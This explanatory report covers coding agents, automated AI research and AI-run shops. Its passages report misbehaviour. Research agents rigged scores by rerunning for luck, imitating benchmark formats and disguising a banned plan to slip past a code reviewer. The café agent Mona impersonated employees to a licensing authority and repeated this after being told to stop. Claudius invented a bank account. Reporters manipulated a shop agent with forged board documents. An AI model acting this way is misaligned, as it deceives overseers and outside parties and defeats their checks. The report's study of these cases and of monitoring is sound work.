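StrongDM's team started in the same month and could use the same models, so the models probably don't explain the different results. StrongDM put a lot of work into scenarios and simulated services, and Horthy describes nothing similar at HumanLayer. HumanLayer also ran its software factory under harsh conditions, because it was testing whether agents would clean up bad code unprompted. Or perhaps StrongDM's code is just as tangled and nobody there has looked. That might not matter while agents can still change the code, but the company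 would discover the problem only when they no longer could.

### Why Horthy blames training

Horthy thinks better testing and more rounds of automated review can't solve the problem, because it comes from how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. His example is a bug in fastlane, an open-source Ruby program that crashed because it didn't check for a missing value. The agent attempts a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. The training software then undoes any changes the agent made to test files and runs the old and new tests. If they all pass, the attempt earns a reward.

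That reward does not depend on whether the next change will be easy to make. The harm from a poor design may take months to appear, and by then nobody can trace it to one decision in one training run. Agents that review code have the same gap in their training, so Horthy expects them to raise the minimum quality without reaching the standard of a good engineer. Bad code also spreads because agents copy patterns from the surrounding files.

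Horthy infers this from public benchmarks, as he can't see what AI companies do in training. If a company has found a way to reward good design, his argument doesn't apply to its models. Joe Ruscio, who interviewed him for Heavybit, suggested having the factory tidy its own code after every fifth feature. Horthy answered that models can reorganise 100,000 lines in an afternoon if somebody tells them what is wrong, but that he nearly always throws away the result of a vague request to make the code better.

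In June 2026 he conceded that he couldn't prove models are bad at maintaining code, because he lacked a good benchmark. By September he was using SlopCodeBench.

### Making agents live with their own code

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a program from scratch and then extends it several times, without knowing what will come next. Most other coding benchmarks present a complete problem once, often in a code base that people designed. The 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench* are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It must then add support for two more programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally three further languages. An agent that wrote rules for Python throughout its first version has to rewrite much of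 it.

At each checkpoint the agent gets the new requirements and its existing code, but no memory of earlier conversations. It never sees the tests or their results. To pass a checkpoint in the strict sense, the program must pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.

None of the 15 models in the paper got through a whole problem this way. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, or 29 out of 196. This understates the agents' ability, because one mistake at the first checkpoint can fail all the later ones. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only what the requirements state or show, at 66.8% of checkpoints. Across models, though, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

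Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so every extra "if" raises it. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and three with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/260, or 77%.

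Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem with eight checkpoints, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240. The function handled seven command options with seven nearly identical blocks of code, where a programmer would have reused one helper function.

### Compared with code that people wrote

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, so human code also erodes, but less often than agents' code.

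The paper also reports that agents' code decays five to seven times faster per step than code in human projects. This figure is harder to interpret because an agent's step is a whole set of new features, while a human project's step is the gap between two randomly chosen changes in its history, which might be a day or a year. Many of the human projects are also mature, whereas the agents were writing small tools from scratch.

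The paper's experiment with prompts gives some reason to doubt that messy code is what makes the agents fail. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity dropped from 0.32 to 0.21. Yet it passed fewer checkpoints, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. If messy code were the main obstacle, cleaner code should have raised the pass rate.

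Horthy could reply that problems with three to eight checkpoints end before tangled code causes trouble, and that his own trouble took months to appear. The instructions also improved mainly the initial code, which in most cases still got worse from there. The later checkpoints may also be harder, which would explain part of the falling pass rate. Researchers could test this by giving agents the last checkpoint of each problem twice, once starting from their own code and once from a well-designed version.

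Agents in SlopCodeBench aren't told when a test fails, but StrongDM's factory depends on such feedback, because its agents keep revising until the scenarios succeed. The low scores on SlopCodeBench therefore show that an agent's first attempt at each new feature still needs a lot of checking, but not that a dark factory must fail.

### The newest models on SlopCodeBench

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, had added several newer models to its results page, *SlopCode Bench*, by November 2026. The last row gives the averages for the 473 human projects.

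| | Passed every test | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.8% | 65.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, passed 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Its code is less wordy than the average human project's, but it still packs too much into a few complicated functions. The models ran at different effort settings, and the setting matters a good deal. At a higher setting, Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the model passed slightly fewer checkpoints and cost four times as much.

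This supports Horthy's view that models have improved less at extending their own code than at solving single problems. He ran six of the benchmark's problems, with 30 checkpoints in total. The two best models, Fable and Sol, each passed ten checkpoints. He warns that the sample is too small to be conclusive. Their score of 33% is about twice the best result on the full benchmark, so he may have picked easier problems.

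### Reading some of the code

HumanLayer has brought back code review, but people now do most of their work before an agent writes the code. The team first agrees on the problem, usually with a mock-up and a way of measuring success. It then settles how the parts of the system will fit together. Next it designs the program itself, including the main functions and what calls what, a step Horthy says most people skip. Small changes still go straight to the agent.

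Horthy would rather spend ten minutes on each step for an 80% chance of being right than try to perfect these plans. He says teams can work two or three times faster this way, compared with the 10 to 100 times that enthusiasts promise for dark factories. He gives no measurements for the speed, and HumanLayer sells software for this process.

PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* describes a position between those of the two companies. PostHog, which makes tools for analysing how people use software, reports that agents write about 70% of its pull requests and that people skim at least 80% of those. By those figures, at most 14% of all its pull requests are written by an agent and merged without anyone looking at them. The figures are the company's own, and skimming may catch far fewer problems than careful reading.

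PostHog also thinks that Horthy has misdiagnosed the problem. It argues that an agent that receives only a written ticket can't design for users' complaints or the company's future needs, because it doesn't know what they are. PostHog would give agents direct access to that information, and thinks it might then be reasonable for no person to read the code. It sells a product built on this idea. PostHog may well be right that agents lack context, but agents on SlopCodeBench repeated the same block of code seven times, and recognizing that as poor design doesn't require customer feedback.

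### Why more code may not mean more software

Faster coding can achieve little when most of the time goes on other work. Horthy describes a larger company where a feature takes two days, with three or four hours spent on coding and the rest on planning, review and testing. If the two days come to 16 working hours and an agent cuts four hours of coding to 20 minutes, coding becomes 12 times faster, but the feature still takes a little over 12 hours. The team can therefore finish about 30% more features.

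MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a similar gap in research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. The match with the example is a coincidence, but this kind of gap would result from a bottleneck in review and testing, or from agents that write more code than the job requires.

Ruscio told Horthy about some experienced founders who had Claude generate the code for their cloud infrastructure in about a day. They expected to review it in a day or two, but it took three weeks, and the final version was about a fifth of the original size.

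Reviewers under this kind of pressure may just let changes through. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) cites a Faros AI report based on two years of data from 22,000 developers. Where teams used AI heavily, 31.3% more pull requests skipped review, and there were 54% more bugs per developer. These are correlations, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways.

The report's most dramatic figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, deserves particular caution. Incidents per month rose by only 57.9%. Together, these figures would mean that the number of pull requests fell by more than half, but the report says that output went up. Faros AI presumably averaged the two figures over different teams or in different ways. The bug figures are more consistent with higher output, since 54% more bugs per developer and 28.7% more per pull request would mean that each developer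 produced about 20% more pull requests.

A pull request can also pass its tests and still not be good enough to merge. Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, scores solutions on whether they work, then again with a judge also assessing their design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks on the first measure but only 15.9% on the second, while Fable 5 solved 46.5% and 29.1%. GPT-5.5 had the best test results of the four models Ehrenberg compares, but it came last once design counted.

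## Research handed to agents

A programmer can usually find out whether code works by running it, and some research questions are nearly as easy to check. To find out which of two settings trains a better language model in five minutes, for example, a computer can try both and compare the scores. For other questions, somebody has to decide what would count as an answer and whether the experiments have produced one. In 2026, agents did well on a range of problems that had an automatic score but badly on two that didn't, although they managed nearly all of the engineering for those two.

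### Karpathy's overnight experiments

Autoresearch is an overnight research loop by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. It gives an agent the code for training a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, the loop fits in three files, and the agent may edit only one. After each edit, the model trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps or discards the edit based on one number.

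The number is the model's bits per byte, which measures how well it predicts text it didn't see in training. A model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits to encode it, so lower is better. Counting per byte also makes comparisons fair between models with different vocabularies. Suppose one model reads text in chunks of four bytes and needs 4 bits per chunk, while another reads chunks of five bytes and needs 4.5 bits. The second model does worse per chunk but better per byte, at 0.9 bits instead of 1.

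The website Garry's List praises the fixed five-minute run time most, because it stays the same whatever the agent changes. A larger model may learn more from each example, but it gets through fewer examples in five minutes, and the score shows whether it did better overall.

The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, according to Karpathy's *AutoResearch Explorer*. Mentat's *autoresearch*, a short summary of the project, reports that one run of about two days made hundreds of edits and kept about twenty, including small changes to the model's design and a corrected training setting. The result beat a record that Karpathy had been tuning by hand. Two days allow at most 576 five-minute experiments, so the agent probably discarded well over nine in ten edits.

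An agent may keep some edits that scored better only by luck, though. If it tried 500 useless edits, and random variation gave each a 2% chance of a better score, it would keep about ten. Repeating the promising runs would eliminate most of these. A change that helps a small model trained for five minutes may also do nothing for a large one trained for weeks, so somebody has to test whether it transfers.

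### Training bad behaviour out of small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar but more elaborate loop for a more useful task. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including sycophancy (abandoning a true answer because the user believes something else), deception, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in data.

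For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score for the other four to see. The agents had to write the paper before they had any results, so they couldn't make up a justification afterwards. They never saw the test questions. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and another instance of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce this rule.

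Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting the hardest benchmark. An ordinary average would give 60% to a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

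Scores rose for all ten behaviours, and the improvement carried over to tests that the agents hadn't worked on. The leading method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost all of the open-ended audits by Petri, a tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so the wider improvement depended heavily on the varied set of benchmarks that people had chosen.

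The methods reduced the behaviours but didn't remove them. For example, the complete system closed only 23% of the gap on sycophancy in one comparison and 29% in another.

### Why 28 researchers were not really competing

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI to find papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen's team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

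The human researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, decline to call this a direct comparison because the researchers who proposed the ideas couldn't see a result and try again.

The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, while people submitted about four ideas per behaviour. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would still score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage, so the human ideas were easy to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to get ahead.

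A fairer contest would give people the same GPU and 48 hours of feedback. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $7,200 per researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, at roughly $4 an hour each, plus GPU time. Even if the researchers won such a contest, many laboratories would still want the agents' methods as a starting point. Chen and colleagues propose roughly this division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

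In 30 new runs, agents were given a human idea to start from. These did no better than 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one approach that built on an earlier paper.

Rewarding agents for a score also gives them a reason to cheat. A monitor that read all 1,601 attempts after the runs found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark's format, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the code reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a method that the paper reports, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top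 three in its group. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, which covers only the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

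### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research where the agent had no numerical score to measure its progress. The agents worked on the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

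One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, GPU time, access to the open web and $3,000 of model use, and could send drafts to AI reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times, but never to suggest an idea. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the papers were too hard to understand. The agents did the rest of the engineering, including surveying the literature, repairing faulty GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave the team predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

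The authors gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact. Viet Nguyen said the second agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Both complained that the writing buried the important points.

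The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the researchers' early ones, but gave up on them too soon. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and spent the remaining days supporting its claim that the task couldn't be done. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

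Over fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer used by Kirgis's agents never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A score would have been more useful. When one of Chen's agents had a weak idea, it got a low score and could see what had worked better for the other agents. Kirgis's agents had to work out from pages of criticism which point was a reason to start again.

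The AI reviewer may not have been good at judging papers either. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether it can tell good papers from bad ones would require giving it both.

The missing score may not fully explain the difference between the two studies. Chen's agents started each attempt in a fresh session and shared their results, while Kirgis's agents worked through one long project and gradually lost track of instructions such as the conference's page limit, which both exceeded. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, and the result was similar. That agent had the opposite trouble with money and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real dataset to work with, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

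The agents did rather well on honesty. They dropped exciting claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five.

### What two rejections can support

Two rejections are little evidence of how often agents would fail at this kind of work. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Two failures would be surprising by the usual 5% standard only if the success rate were above about 78%. The study therefore counts against the claim that these agents can reliably take over a research project, but it is too small to show whether they would succeed one time in three or never.

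The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues admit that several core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews, and logs where they could, so that others can disagree. The set-up may have been slightly unfair to the agents, which had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

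Their main alternative was blind peer review, which other groups have used to show that AI can write publishable papers. But a company can submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. Reviewers also disagree a lot. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Having experts read two papers closely probably gives better evidence than one lucky acceptance. A better version would have experts who had worked on neither paper compare the agent's paper with the human authors' paper without knowing which was which.

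How the agents fail is more informative than their scores. An agent that abandons its best idea after a few hours, with most of its budget left, needs someone to tell it to go back to it. It is still unclear whether this takes a skilled researcher or whether a better reviewer agent would do.

### OpenAI's research intern

The companies that make these agents also use them for research, on a much larger scale. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

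By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person there worked. This figure measures only running time, so hours spent on dead ends count in full. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices.

Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with the company's definition, since interns work under direction and many need help more than once a day. But this isn't a system that people can leave alone until it finishes. The figure also doesn't distinguish between answering a quick question and rescuing the system from complete failure, which require very different amounts of effort from the researcher.

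Another AI agent judged whether the tasks succeeded, counting only those whose outcome it could determine. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier for agents, so their success rate across everything researchers ask of them may be lower. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' work using a list of tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. The tasks range from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Use of agents rose in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. People still set the priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to train or release larger models. Kirgis's agents had trouble with similar decisions.

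### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. On this index, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where no person is involved at all. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter here:

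| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct the work closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level request | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so Claude worked under close direction for most of it. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

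Anthropic built the index from records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. The models might overstate Claude's part, or the records might leave out a conversation in which a person solved the hard part. People could check the ratings fairly easily by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' answers. The total also depends on how one divides up the work. If an agent writes ten experiments in an afternoon and a researcher spends a week deciding which question to ask, counting tasks would give the agent a much larger share than counting hours.

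Supervision can also mean automated checks, human review, or both. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automatic review. People saw about 50 of those. Researchers presumably also check the results of work they asked for, but people review very few of the individual steps. Without knowing what share of the actions it should block the monitor actually catches, the low number of blocks could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

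For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to private data and had the right to remove confidential information from what they published. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its general conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

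METR also reviewed Anthropic's August account of the risks of automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access to the same private data did not settle the question, so the 26% is best read as a rough figure.

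### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the answer even when the question is open-ended. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an AI model in October 2026. A proof assistant had checked the proofs in some of them, and mathematicians had yet to read others.

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the earlier ones. A mathematician can then skip the steps but still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement. Suppose a manuscript claims a result about all prime numbers above 100, but the formal version covers only even prime numbers above 100. No such numbers exist, so the formal statement is true and easy to prove, but useless. Software tests have the same problem when the expected result, such as a library fine, is wrong.

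An unchecked manuscript takes much longer to review. Small chances of error add up over a long proof, as they do over a long agent run, and an expert may have to read most of the proof to find a single gap. At a week per manuscript, one person would need almost 14 years to read all 722. Some of the proofs may be wrong, so the number of new theorems could be much smaller than the number of manuscripts. A mathematician also has to judge whether a correct result is new and interesting, because a proof assistant checks only whether the proof is correct.

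## A shop and freelance jobs run by AI

An agent running a business has far fewer ways to check its work than one doing programming or mathematics. No test can show that $3 is the right price for a can of cola. The effect on profit appears in the accounts weeks later, and even then a bad month may be due to the weather. Customers also want discounts, suppliers want higher prices, and some of them will lie to get them.

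Since 2025, the safety-testing company Andon Labs has had AI agents run a shop, a café and, together with Anthropic, vending machines. The agents do most of the office work, but the shop and the café have lost money. In a simulated version of the vending business, the newest models make good profits and often cheat.

### Claude's first month as a shopkeeper

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

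Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the part of the wholesaler, which Claudius didn't know.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused to sell dangerous items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its balance fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

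Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts and some free items. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. On a can that cost the shop $2 and sold for $3, that discount would cut the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

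On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after explaining the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it. Invented details can be harder to catch in a shop than in coding, where an invented function usually causes an error when the program runs. An invented bank account causes no error until a customer tries to pay.

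### Better models or better procedures?

The second phase went much better. By December 2025, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), and Claudius had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. It now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed a good deal else:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, which made selling at a loss less likely.
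- It had software for keeping track of customers and orders, and a web browser for comparing suppliers.
- It could collect payment before ordering something special.
- Its instructions made it research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either.
- A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods.
- A third agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

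Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes. It raised quoted prices and waiting times but made them more realistic. Clothius also helped, probably because its separate job let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Seymour Cash was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount cost only part of it. Cash turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Coding agents that review each other's work may have the same problem.

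The published results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic introduced new models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees were getting bored with pestering Claudius for deals, which would have improved results whichever model ran the shop. Separating these effects would take four shops, pairing the old and new models with both the old and new procedures. Some of the improvement clearly came from the procedures, though, because even a less capable model can avoid selling below the purchase price when it can see that price.

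People also still did a lot of the work. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. Others delivered the goods, filled the shelves and got the agents out of trouble.

The agents made mistakes fairly often. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on what to name the CEO agent, Claudius also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

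Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the agent in the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. One reporter targeted the version with a chief executive, using forged board documents that claimed to suspend Cash's power to approve decisions.

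Better procedures help the agent deal with honest customers because they supply facts it would otherwise guess. They help much less when a customer supplies false information, such as fake minutes of a board meeting. A human shopkeeper would question why a customer had such a document.

### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Marina district run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna handles the banking, bookkeeping, purchasing, prices and staff schedules, and can watch the shop through security cameras. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

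After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for running Luna. So even if the shop had spent nothing on stock, premises or wages, it would only have covered the cost of running Luna. That cost is roughly $4,000 a month, which a busier shop might well afford.

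Some of Luna's prices probably hurt the shop. It charged $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. An employee said that much of the other stock came from Amazon, where customers could presumably have bought it themselves.

Luna was a popular boss. It was generous with days off and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the attendance policy, which Luna had written itself and forgotten. A manager has to keep track of its own rules over several months, and Claudius also had trouble doing this with its discounts.

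Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers checked for compliance themselves. Lukas Petersson, a founder, is glad that Luna treats people kindly, but told reporters that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini. To find a barista, the café's lead agent posted advertisements, read applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of coffee and food but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

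Mona was often wrong about what the café needed. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

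More seriously, Mona overreached in its dealings with a public authority. It emailed the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that a human name would get a faster reply. After someone told it to stop, it did the same under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A rule in the email software that allowed only Mona's own name would have prevented this.

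In November the café was still not making a profit, although Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) describes an empty display case. Over the summer Mona had stopped buying pastries and all other fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista, said that lunchtime customers asked for something to eat and walked out.

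Suppose the café buys 20 buns a day at $1.50 each and sells 15 of them at $4. It throws away $7.50 worth and still makes a $30 profit. If it stops buying buns, it eliminates the waste but loses that profit, along with the sale of the coffee those 15 people would have bought. Waste is easy to count, but lost customers don't appear in the records. Mona's decision therefore resembles that of a coding agent that changes a test's expected answer to make it pass, except that no reviewer rejected Mona's decision.

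Andon Labs says it runs the café to show how agents fail, not to make money, so from its point of view a loss is not a failure. The company formally employs the workers, and their livelihoods don't depend on an agent's judgement alone. Its staff also review much of what the agents do. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that its network of vending machines was still small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. A chain with 500 shops couldn't supervise its AI managers that way.

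### A year with a simulated vending machine

Real shops are slow and expensive to run, and nobody can restart one with a different model, so Andon Labs also tests models in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) first had models run a simulated vending machine in early 2025. Ordering, pricing and paying fees were each simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens, and results varied widely even between runs of the same model.

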